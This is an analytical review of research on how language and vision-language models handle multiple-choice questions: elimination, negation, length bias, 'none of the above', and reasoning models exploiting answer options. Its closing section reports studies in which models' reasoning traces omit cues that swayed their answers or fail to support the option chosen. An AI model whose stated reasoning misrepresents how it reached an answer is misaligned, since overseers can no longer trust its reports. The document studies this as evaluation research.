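Some questions only require comparing the options. To find which of four years had the highest sales, a reader can compare four bars without reading any values. Rejecting an option can also be much more reliable than reading a value. The model with a standard deviation of 5 gives a reading closer to 41 than to the correct 62 less than 2% of the time, so it can safely reject 41 even though it can't be trusted to report 62.

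Doctors reason by elimination when no test can confirm a condition. *Irritable Bowel Syndrome Care in Catalonia*, an interview study, describes the syndrome as one such condition, and a primary care physician interviewed there says the first step is to rule out the worst possibilities. Ruling out a cause can help even if the actual cause remains unknown. In an example from *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry*, a doctor who rules out an underactive thyroid in a patient with low mood learns that thyroid hormone won't help. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger mention diagnosis by elimination as a reason to want language models that can reason this way, but on text-only questions they found models worse at it than at choosing the answer directly.

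People use elimination in exams with some care. In *Problem‐solving strategies used in anatomical multiple‐choice questions* (Kolomitro, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2020), 92 anatomy students explained their thinking as they worked. They checked options against what they knew or against the data in the question, and sometimes kept an option open until they had looked at the rest. A procedure that strikes out options permanently can't do this, and if it removes the correct answer, no later step can recover it. Some teachers award marks for striking out wrong options, a scheme that Bradhard tried with 29 statistics students in *Use of the coombs elimination procedure in classroom tests*.

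The objection to elimination is mostly about measurement. Someone who asks a model to read a chart at work doesn't supply the right answer along with three wrong ones. A model that scores 95% on widely spaced options and 46% on free responses has reasoned soundly both times, but only the 46% indicates how accurate it will be for that person. There is also some evidence that starting from the options is a poor habit. *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, an eye-tracking study of medical exam questions, found that looking at the options before the patient's details was generally unsuccessful, though it cautions that people who already know the material may simply work in a different order.

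### When a rejection is wrong or the key is missing

A false rejection does the most damage when several rejections depend on the same mistake. If a model reads July's bar instead of June's, it gets 85 and rejects 41, 58 and 62. All three rejections depend on the misread bar, so they aren't separate checks, and the 0.9-per-step calculation doesn't apply.

A model can also reject an option for reasons unrelated to the image. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested this on photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified birds correctly 64.9% of the time when all four descriptions were long. Its accuracy fell to 26.6%, barely above chance, when the correct description was short and the other three were long. Since the birds were the same, the model was in effect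 rejecting the right answer because it was short.

If the correct answer is missing from the options, even correctly rejecting options can lead to a wrong answer, because the one that remains is also wrong. For example, if the correct answer is 62 and the options are 22, 42 and 82, a model that reads 62 and chooses the nearest option will pick 42 or 82, although both are 20 away. Ma and Du's rule has the same weakness, since at least one option always scores at or above the average and so is kept. A rule that rejected every option more than 10 away from the model's reading would reject all three, and the model could then report that none fits.

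Doctors often face this problem because their list of possible causes may be incomplete. *A narrative review of the literature on illness uncertainty* cites a survey on children's chronic pain in which nearly half of the children, and more than a third of the parents, believed the pain had a cause nobody had found yet.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also removed the correct answer from their photograph questions, making "none of the above" the right choice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 3.2% of the time on birds and 3.8% on dogs, and InternVL 2.5-8B chose it 17.7% and 33.5% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%. When the distractors in the dog questions came from unrelated subjects, both models chose "none of the above" almost every time. They could reject every option when all were obviously wrong, but usually failed when the options resembled the right answer. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024),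 in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, had already found that GPT-4V and most other vision-language models of the time struggled to withhold an answer when a question about an image had no correct option.

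## What happens when models are told to eliminate

A prompt can make a model eliminate options by asking for the wrong ones instead of the right one. If exactly one option is correct, each answer determines the other, so a consistent model should do equally well on both tasks. In most experiments so far, models did worse when asked for the wrong options.

### Naming the wrong option in text-only questions

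Balepur and colleagues ran an early test of this on text-only questions. They kept the correct answer and one distractor for each question, so identifying the wrong option also identified the right one. They tested seven models from 2023 on 500 questions from each of four sets, two on common sense and two on school science. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. One version asked for the answer letter immediately, and another asked for reasoning first.

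Asking for the wrong option gave lower accuracy in all 56 comparisons. These are the results for four of the models on CommonsenseQA, in per cent, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Name the right option | Name the wrong option | Right option, with trace | Wrong option, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85.8 | 26.6 | 86.8 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 93.0 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 80.8 |
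| Falcon 180B | 92.4 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 93.7 | 85.3 |

LLaMA-2 13B scored far below chance when the prompt asked for the wrong option. It picked the right option about three times out of four, so it was mostly answering as if asked for the right one. The larger models did much better. Falcon 180B's gap was only 1.2 points without a trace, which could be luck, but grew to 14 with one.

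Some of the traces show how this happens. One question was which biomolecule has no carbon–nitrogen bond, with nucleic acid and carbohydrate as the options. The model correctly explained that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, but then named carbohydrate, the correct answer, as the incorrect option. Balepur and colleagues found many such mix-ups on questions that already contained a "not". They suspect that training text contains far more explanations of why an answer is right than of why one is wrong.

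The two prompts also produced different answers more often than random variation would explain. On the OpenBookQA science questions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 98.2% of the time when asked twice for the right option. The option it chose directly matched the one left after elimination only 72.3% of the time. Since its accuracy was 89.2% when choosing directly and 74.5% when eliminating, it must have been right only when choosing directly on about 21% of the questions, and right only when eliminating on about 6%.

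Balepur and colleagues then restored the full lists of options and had LLaMA-2 eliminate them one at a time, with no record of its earlier decisions. The table shows results for LLaMA-2 70B on the five-option CommonsenseQA questions, without traces. The last column gives its accuracy if it stops eliminating at that point and picks the best remaining option.

| Options struck out | Key still in the list (%) | Accuracy (%) |
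|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 81.4 |
| 1 | 94.2 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| 3 | 78.8 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 63.6 | 63.6 |

The model's rejections were much better than random ones, which would leave the correct answer as the last option only 20% of the time. But each further rejection lowered its final accuracy. The first rejection kept the correct answer 94% of the time, and the fourth, which was the hardest, kept it only 81% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version tended to reject the correct answer, keeping it to the end on only 8.4% of the questions, well below chance.

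These models are old, and Balepur and colleagues left out arithmetic questions, because nobody can explain why 4 is the wrong value of 2 + 2 × 2 without working out that the value is 6. That omission matters for charts, because the June question has the same problem. Rejecting 58 takes almost as precise a reading as choosing 62, so elimination saves the model very little reading when the options are close together.

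### Confirming and denying the same options

*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) introduced a score for this kind of contradiction. In one of its text-only examples, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It chose 9, the right answer, when asked for the correct options, but listed 9, 10 and 11 when asked for the incorrect ones, which would leave 7 and 8 as correct.

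To get the score, Ahn and Yin compare the options that the model confirms, $A_{\text{direct}}$, with the options left over after it names the incorrect ones, $A_{\text{reverse}}$, from the full list $A$:

$$\text{PRIN} = 1 - F_1\big(A_{\text{direct}},\; A \setminus A_{\text{reverse}}\big), \qquad F_1(X, Y) = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

A score of 0 means the two sets are identical, and a score of 1 means they share nothing, as in the GPT-4 example. Averaged over three sets of mathematics and equation questions, GPT-4 scored 0.40 and Llama-3-8B, the least consistent of the six models, scored 0.80.

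The score also counts incomplete lists as inconsistency. A model that confirms 9, names only 11 as incorrect and stops has not contradicted itself, but it leaves four options unclassified and scores 0.6. Some high scores may therefore come from models that stopped listing too early. Ahn and Yin also found that models with higher scores tended to do worse on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67 across six models), which suggests the wording of the request is part of the problem. Giving GPT-4 a worked solution for each option reduced the inconsistency, and so did adding a sentence that explained what "incorrect options" meant.

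When a model gives conflicting answers to prompts for the correct and incorrect options, the disagreement can be useful if the model is strong enough. Ahn and Yin accepted an answer only when both prompts supported it. On one set of five-option mathematics questions, GPT-4 got 82.0% right this way, compared with 79.5% from a majority vote over repeated attempts. Llama-3-8B gained almost nothing because it did very badly when asked for the incorrect options.

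Some newer models have closed the accuracy gap on text-only questions. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on exam questions from 17 subjects. It scored 65.5% when asked for the correct options and 65.4% when asked for the incorrect ones. But of the questions it answered correctly with at least one prompt, it answered only 75% correctly with both. This means it got about 56% of all the questions right both ways and about 9% right with each prompt alone. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain some of this mismatch, since any rephrasing changes some answers.

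Gao and colleagues also added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt and compared the model's internal activity at that token. The two wordings produced clearly different activity in the middle layers. Copying the activity from one prompt into the other changed some of the answers and raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points across two models. The prompt for incorrect options therefore seems to make the model compute its answer somewhat differently.

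### Negated questions about charts

The closest test of this on charts is *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which pairs ordinary questions about images with negated ones. Each question has two options, the original correct answer and one distractor. GPT-4o rewrote the questions so that the distractor became correct, for example changing "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?" In a manual check of 100 rewritten questions, 97 were sound.

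On one group of questions about charts, diagrams, tables and scanned documents, including some from ChartQA and AI2D, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 89.4% on the original questions and 53.0% on the negated ones. The much larger Molmo-72B fell from 89.0% to 72.1%. A 7-billion-parameter version of Molmo fell from 81.4% to 33.6%, so on about two thirds of the negated questions it gave the answer to the original question.

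These drops can't come from the images, which were the same in both versions. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models see too little negation in training. Only 1.1% of the conversations in the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, contain the word "not".

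The models in *NegVQA* date from 2024 or earlier, and newer vision-language models may handle negation better. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that text-only models, both open and commercial, still struggle with negated questions. When a question asks for something other than the usual answer, models often default to a particular alternative, which works unless the question rules that alternative out.

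### Finding the false statement about a chart

Some exam questions require this kind of judgement. In the English section of South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT, students see a chart with five statements about it and have to find the one that the chart contradicts. For *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini draft questions of this type for 100 of the more complex charts in *ChartQAPro*, then corrected the drafts. They also collected 208 real questions about simpler charts from Korean high school exams.

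Shin and colleagues then damaged the 100 charts. They applied ten kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and heavy compression, at a mild and a strong level. Separately, they covered up to 7% of each image, either over the text and other parts likely to matter or over a less important area such as a corner. These are the scores in per cent, where guessing one statement would score 20:

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
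|---|---|---|---|
| School exams, years 1 and 2 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| School exams, year 3 | 88 | 91 | 94 |
| New questions, clean charts | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| New questions, important parts covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| New questions, corner covered | 67 | 69 | 86 |
| New questions, strong compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| New questions, strong motion blur | 49 | 45 | 77 |
| New questions, strong defocus blur | 54 | 51 | 50 |

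On the new questions, each point is one question, so a difference of three or four points means little. The table leaves out strong Gaussian blur, strong impulse noise and strong loss of contrast because the paper lists identical results for Claude and Gemini under these conditions, including the number of responses that reported a problem with the image. This looks like a copying error.

Shin and colleagues present the dataset as a test of prompt-reverse inconsistency, in which a model contradicts itself when asked to confirm and then to deny the same statements. However, they report results only for the prompt that asks for the false statement. To measure contradiction, they would also have to ask which statements are true and compare the answers. *Losing the Plot* is evidence about how well models find an error in a list of claims, and *NegVQA* is better evidence about the effect of the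 wording.

The school exam results also suggest that the wording wasn't the main difficulty. The exams ask for the false statement too, and all three models answered at least 97% of the year 1 and 2 questions correctly. Scores fell when the charts and statements became more complex. The exams have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but the gap between 97% and 70% is probably too large for that alone to explain.

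A list of five statements gives a model five chances to misread the chart. A model that judged each statement separately with 93% accuracy would judge all five correctly on about 70% of the questions, which is GPT-4o's score. One mistake can make a true statement look false, leaving the model with two candidates. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes named more than one statement, and Shin and colleagues marked these answers wrong unless the model singled out the correct one. Gemini usually settled on one, which may account for part of its lead.

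The models scored 10 to 12 points lower when an important part of the chart was covered. They lost these points because information was missing altogether, yet they seldom mentioned that anything was hidden. They mentioned blur more often. Claude reported poor image quality on 25 of the 100 charts with strong motion blur, and these reports probably lowered its score. The models nearly always answered when charts had noise, compression or covered areas.

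A model can still reach a sound answer when part of a chart is covered. If exactly one of five statements is false and the hidden label matters only to the third, the model can check the other four, find them all true, and conclude that the third is false. But if it misreads the chart and judges one of those four false, it will choose the wrong statement, and it can't check the third to catch the mistake.

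### Long options and short options

Rejections can also depend on an option's length, as one result in the previous section showed. That result comes from the study by Atabuzzaman and colleagues at Virginia Tech. Each of its 5,976 questions pairs a photograph of a bird, dog, car, aircraft or dish with four descriptions, only one of which fits. The other three describe similar things, such as other species of bird. In one version the descriptions include the name of the species or of the car or aircraft model, and in another they cover only appearance.

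GPT-4o rewrote each question in four forms: all four options long, all four about half that length, the correct option short and the wrong ones long, and the correct option long and the wrong ones short. The correct option kept the same letter in all four forms, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain the differences. The short descriptions still gave two or three visible features.

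The previous section reported that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 26.6%, a result from tests on birds without names. The model scored 61.0% when all the options were short, so the short descriptions held nearly enough information. It scored 93.4% when the correct answer was long and the distractors were short. The larger commercial models also favored long options, though less strongly. GPT-4o scored 45.2% when the correct answer was short and 92.8% when it was long, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% and 80.0%.

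In a further test on birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.0% when the options were only species names. Adding descriptions to only the distractors cut this to 53.3%, and adding one to only the correct answer raised it to 93.2%. Part of the rise may be legitimate, because a correct description gives the model useful information. The fall is harder to justify, because the distractors' descriptions didn't fit the photograph and should have made them easier to reject.

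Atabuzzaman and colleagues examined the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where the preference for length arises. The model normally produces an answer only after its last layer, but they applied the final output step to the result of every layer and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. On 200 bird questions with a short key, the early layers showed no preference for length. From layer 14, the longest distractor had a higher probability on average than the key, and from about layer 24 the model's answer no longer changed. The model got 144 of the 200 questions wrong, and on those the late layers gave each long distractor an average probability of 0.31 and the key 0.10.

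The paper's results don't establish its conclusion that the late layers suppress visual evidence the early layers already hold. The conclusion may be right, but the early layers gave the key a probability close to 0.25, the same as guessing. The researchers also tried a rule that relied on the early layers whenever they disagreed with the final answer in a way related to length. The rule raised accuracy from 26.6% to 45.5% with a short key but cut it from 93.4% to 24.7% with a long one, so the average of the two fell from 60% to 35%. If the early layers had already identified the bird, the rule should have done much better.

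Blurring the photographs increased the effect of option length on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. When all the options were long, blurring reduced its accuracy from 64.9% to 35.7%. On the blurred photographs, it scored 11.7% when the correct option was short but still scored 83.7% when the correct option was long. A model that can't read a chart may also rely on length when the options are statements, but length can't affect its choice much when they are numbers of about the same size. *Losing the Plot* used statements, so its blurred charts would be a good place to test this.

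### Selection by rejection

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then tried selection by rejection, a prompt that tells the model to name the three wrong options and takes the one left over as its answer. They hoped that rejecting options explicitly would make the model rely on the photograph instead of on length. They tested two small models on birds and dogs. These are the accuracies on birds without names, in per cent:

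| Model and prompt | All long | All short | Short key | Long key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct choice | 64.9 | 61.0 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rejection | 52.8 | 52.4 | 31.4 | 81.8 |
| InternVL 2.5-8B, direct choice | 62.5 | 57.1 | 37.8 | 88.3 |
| InternVL 2.5-8B, rejection | 56.8 | 49.8 | 33.1 | 82.9 |

Rejecting options lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 12.1 points in every comparison with equally long options, including the comparisons on dogs and those with names. The paper reports, without giving counts, that the models' reasons for rejecting options usually sounded plausible but often had no basis in the photograph or the text.

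It also claims that rejection reinforces the preference for long options. The size of that preference is the gap between accuracy with a long key and accuracy with a short one, which the paper's own tables give in percentage points:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct choice | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rejection | InternVL 2.5-8B, direct choice | InternVL 2.5-8B, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, without names | 66.8 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 49.8 |
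| Birds, with names | 43.2 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Dogs, without names | 57.7 | 32.0 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| Dogs, with names | 34.5 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

The claim fits InternVL, whose gap grew in three of the four settings. It doesn't fit Qwen, whose gap shrank in all four.

A model that answers more questions at random has a smaller gap, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen relied less on length. If the rejection prompt made Qwen guess on some questions and changed nothing on the rest, its drop in accuracy from 64.9% to 52.8% on birds without names would mean that it guessed on about 30% of those questions, since guesses are right 25% of the time. Guessing that often would shrink the gap from 66.8 to about 47 points, and the measured gap was 50.4. The same calculation roughly predicts the gaps in the two settings with names. The gap shrank much more than guessing would explain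 only on dogs without names, where it was 32 points against a predicted 44 or 45.

The tables therefore support the narrower conclusion that rejection made both models less accurate and did not reliably reduce their preference for long options. Both models are small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Two other prompts in the same study reduced the preference more. One had a model describe the photograph first, then answer with the description available. With descriptions written by GPT-4o, Qwen's gap on birds without names fell from 66.8 to 22.3 points, and its accuracy when all options were long rose slightly, from 64.9% to 67.0%. Guessing would have lowered accuracy, so it can't explain the smaller gap. When Qwen wrote its own descriptions, the gap fell to 29.2 points but accuracy dropped to 59.3%.

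The other prompt asked a separate yes/no question about each option and chose the one with the highest probability of "yes". On birds with names, Qwen scored 69.1% with a short key and 70.4% with a long one, so the preference almost disappeared. The correct baseline for the 69.1% is 50.7%, not the 26.6% used in the paper, which is the score without names. But with all options long, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.2%, perhaps because the model could no longer compare similar species side by side.

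Both prompts at least partly separate looking at the image from comparing the options. Selection by rejection keeps all the options in view and requires three judgements instead of one.

### When no option is right

Choosing an answer by eliminating the others always leaves one option, even if all of them are wrong. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested whether models notice this by adding "none of the above" in two ways, again on photographs and with the ordinary prompt.

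One test added a fifth option but kept the correct answer in the list, so choosing the fifth option was always a mistake. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on birds without names hardly changed, falling from 64.9% to 64.1%. InternVL 2.5-8B lost 3.2 points on the same bird questions and 8.7 on dogs without names.

The other test, from the previous section, removed the correct answer from the options. Qwen then chose "none of the above" on only 3.2% of the bird questions and InternVL on 17.7%. Adding the species names raised these figures to 20.0% and 23.0%, still below chance. Both models had done well when the distractors were unrelated, so they understood the option and could use it. "None of the above" was always the last option, so a dislike of the last letter may have lowered the scores, but that can't explain such a large difference between easy and hard distractors.

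A model can also choose "none of the above" for the wrong reason. On blurred photographs with the correct answer still listed, InternVL chose "none of the above" 85% to 97% of the time, and Qwen 5% to 10%. InternVL's behaviour looks sensible for images it could barely make out. But on clear photographs with no correct option, it chose "none of the above" less often than chance on birds, and only about a third of the time on dogs. It seems to use the option when it can't make out the image, and much less often when it can and no option is correct.

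## How reasoning models use the options unprompted

Models also eliminate options when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Reasoning models have the most room to do this because developers train them to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Elimination may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained more from writing a trace on the four-option questions in *ChartQAPro* than on the free-response ones.

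Options let a model work backwards from the possible answers as well as forwards from the question. On an algebra question, it can put each option into the equation and keep the one that fits. On the June question, a model that reads the bar as 70 can find that 70 isn't an option and reread the bar.

### The same questions with and without options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options add to scores by running 27 language models on 15 text-only benchmarks in science, mathematics, economics and other subjects. They removed questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following". This cut one benchmark from 12,032 questions to 7,130. For benchmarks that had no options, they mostly used existing multiple-choice versions, whose distractors were wrong answers from 60 open models.

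Each model answered in several formats. It saw only the question, only the options, both together before writing its trace, or the question first and the options after it had finished reasoning. Raman and colleagues also replaced one of the options with "none of the above" in some versions.

They define exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with the options in view, $A_{FT}$ is accuracy on the same questions as free responses, and $k$ is the number of options. Rearranging makes the formula easier to read:

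$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the score of a model that answers every question it can without the options and guesses at random on the rest. $E$ is the accuracy left after subtracting that score.

OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% without options, and nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with them. If o3 scored exactly 90% on four-option questions, then

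$$E = (0.90 - 0.25) - 0.7734 \times 0.75 \approx 0.65 - 0.58 = 0.07$$

or 7 extra correct answers per 100 questions. Even a perfect score with options would give only 0.17. A model that does well without options can't score high on this measure, so a low $E$ for o3 wouldn't show that it ignores the options.

### How much the options added

Raman and colleagues report that every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher than in free response when it saw the options before reasoning, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. That can't be true of o3, whose free-response score left at most 23 points to gain. Scores with options stayed close to free-response scores only when the models finished reasoning before they saw the options.

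Strict grading may explain some of the gap. The grading program rounds the correct answer to as many decimal places as the model gave and then requires an exact match. If the correct answer is 4.87 and a model replies 4.8712, the program marks it wrong, although the same model would pick 4.87 from a list.

Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. The model had chosen the option closest to its own free-response answer in only about 23% of these cases. The share was much higher for some small models without reasoning training, such as Gemma-3-12B at 86%. Reasoning models therefore got most of their gain from the options in other ways, probably including putting each option into the equation, which Raman and colleagues had seen models do in earlier work.

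The gain was smaller when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. It replaced the correct answer on $1/k$ of the questions, where $k$ is the number of options, and a wrong one on the rest, so always choosing it would score no better than chance. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the ordinary options, even though they had first reasoned without seeing any options.

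Some models chose the added option, "none of the above", much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. DeepSeek R1 70B chose it on 58% of the questions where it was right and 6% of the others. Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models followed this pattern, but in their figures QwQ-32B chose it about equally often in both cases, 36% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

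Harder distractors were a less reliable remedy. MMLU is a knowledge test with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten. Raman and colleagues gave models the options without the questions and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect accuracy. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models scored higher, and the reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

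### Applying the measure to a chart

The free-response term in $E$ assumes that a model either knows the answer or has to guess. A chart reader often has something in between, a rough reading, and the measure counts the benefit of rounding that reading to an option as exploitation. The simulated readers of the June bar from earlier show how much this matters. They never look at the options until they have a reading, and then they pick the nearest one. Their values of $E$, in percentage points, are:

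| Standard deviation of the reading | Options 41, 58, 62, 85 | Options 22, 42, 62, 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 36 |
| 10 | 2 | 25 |

With widely spaced options, the middle reader gets 36 points by rounding alone, about as large as the gaps Raman and colleagues found. When 58 is one of the options, its score drops to 5. Anyone who applied $E$ to a chart benchmark would therefore need to check how often the chosen option was simply the nearest one, as Raman and colleagues did.

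A large gain with options may also have nothing to do with reasoning. The 3D-object benchmark in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a test with five options in a fixed layout. One model scored 100% on it without seeing the images by always choosing the third option.

### What models write when they see only the options

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that many of the ways models use the options are more legitimate than the word "exploitation" suggests. They tested 12 models on 1,000 text-only items from each of three benchmarks. The models answered each item both in full and with the question removed, with and without a reasoning trace.

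All the models beat chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25%. Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. GPT-5 Mini wrote longer reasoning traces at higher effort settings, but its accuracy from the options alone barely rose.

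To see how models manage this, one of the researchers read 180 traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B had written from ARC options alone, half of them ending in a correct answer. A colleague labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed 93% of the time. The traces contained five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are false, as when a trace rejects a food chain because spiders don't eat grass
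- noticing a property that some options share
- guessing the missing question and answering it
- relying on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

The models were surprisingly good at guessing the question from the options. Gemini, given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data, though no guess matched the original word for word.

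Eliminating options didn't clearly help or hurt. In a regression on the ARC traces, traces that used elimination were slightly more likely to end with the correct answer, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Traces that used superficial cues were more likely to end with a wrong answer (p = 0.002). On MMLU, none of the strategies predicted a correct answer.

The prompts told models to use "any strategy necessary", so these traces weren't entirely spontaneous. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini's options-only score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4%, and Balepur and colleagues attributed such drops mainly to models declining to answer. They also found elimination in traces for complete questions. There, the models usually used superficial cues after solving the problem, to check, for example, whether a turtle could move that fast.

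### Where the two studies disagree

Studies disagree about how much reasoning increases exploitation of the options. In the options-only test that Raman and colleagues ran, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning makes exploitation worse. Balepur and colleagues found only modest gains from reasoning. Their comparison is the better test of reasoning because it switches the reasoning trace on and off within one model. The reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study also differ from the rest in their training, and many are newer.

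They also disagree about what it means when a model succeeds by using the options. Raman and colleagues argue that accuracy that disappears without the options doesn't reflect the ability the benchmark claims to measure, and they recommend reporting reasoning and selection separately. Balepur and colleagues reply that a model which rejects a false food chain is using the biology the question was meant to test. They would read the traces to find the faulty questions and fix them.

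Both positions are reasonable for a science exam. The defence is much weaker for a chart test, which is meant to measure how well a model reads the figure. A model that rejects an oil price because it remembers the market in 2015 is using real knowledge, but it isn't reading the chart. If it rejects 41 because the June bar is clearly above the middle of the axis, it is reading the figure, if only roughly. The trace study can't distinguish these cases, because its models had no figure. It also doesn't explain the gap of 30 to 40 points, which arose when the question was shown.

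### Evidence from diagrams, images and video

No study appears to have repeated either experiment on charts. The nearest evidence on diagrams comes from *DatBench* (2026), in which the data company DatologyAI removed the options from AI2D, the school-science diagram benchmark. Average accuracy across 27 small models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. With four options, that gives an exploitation score of about 22 points:

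$$E = (0.7756 - 0.25) - 0.4053 \times 0.75 \approx 0.22$$

Some of the 22-point gap may come from questions that are vague without their options, or from mistakes by the AI judge that marked the free responses. DatologyAI says the gap narrows for stronger models, but the model with the best multiple-choice score still lost nearly 35 points. The experiment did not vary the timing of the options or the use of traces.

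In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from MMMU, a college-level benchmark with many kinds of image, so that models had to answer without a list of options. GPT-5's score fell from 79.2% to 59.5%. If all the questions had four options, $E$ would be about 10 points. This may be too high, because 18% of the questions became lists of true/false judgements, where one wrong judgement probably makes the whole answer wrong.

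Training can teach a model to depend on options. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, rewarding only the final answer. Its MMMU accuracy rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with options and fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. This kind of training doesn't discourage rejecting options for bad reasons, because any trace that ends on the right letter gets the full reward.

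In the closest repeat of the timing experiment, Piercy and colleagues tested agents that search a video over many steps, using six benchmarks. The agents saw the options at the start, halfway through or only at the last step. Across 18 pairings of agent and benchmark, scores with the options shown only at the last step were within 3.4 points of scores with the options shown from the start. So the agents gained little from having the options while they searched.

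These agents still had the full record of their search when the options appeared and could weigh each option against it. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that holding options back prevents inflated scores. Raman and colleagues warn that reasoning models can exploit options in the same way at a late stage. On one benchmark, an agent called Gaia scored 66.6% when it chose from the options at the end, but 47.2% when a separate model matched its free response to the nearest option. The gap shows that, as with the text-only questions, the agent did more than pick the option closest to its own answer.

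### Whether a trace records how the model answered

Researchers could find elimination by reading reasoning traces if the traces were always faithful, meaning that the reasoning in them produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues checked their models' traces in three ways. The models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, and in more than 90% of cases GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked. In the third check, the researchers altered the options on 42 questions by duplicating the correct option, adding a synonym for it, making it false or adding a nonsense option such as "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

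These checks don't rule out that a model settled on an answer first and then wrote a justification. Such a model would also keep the same answer with and without a trace, and its justification would also reveal its choice. The tampering test is weak too, because the tampering was hard to miss. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't prove faithfulness and treat the traces as "soft evidence".

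One of their cases is more convincing because the reason in the trace also fit the model's answer after an option was changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. The engine was the right answer to the hidden question, which asked what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini chose the bottle. The stated reason had decided the answer, at least on that question.

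Reasoning traces often omit subtler influences. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave vision-language models photographs and asked which of two objects was closer to the camera. They added cues such as a written hint, asterisks around one option, a different order of options or a thicker box around one object. For questions where the cue changed the answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the cue's influence.

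Models without reinforcement-learning training in reasoning almost never mentioned that a cue had influenced their answers. Models with that training often mentioned following a written hint, but rarely mentioned being influenced by the thickness of a box or the position of an object. Some reasoning traces contradicted themselves. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

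Liu and colleagues found similar contradictions in four open vision-language models on MMMU. They examined questions that a model answered correctly with the ordinary options but got wrong once "none of the above" replaced the correct one. In 47% to 64% of these cases, depending on the model, the trace didn't support the option chosen. Often the model had reached the right answer, failed to find it on the list and picked a distractor anyway. With the ordinary options, the rate was 12% to 22%. The higher rates don't apply to traces in general, because the researchers selected questions on which the models failed.

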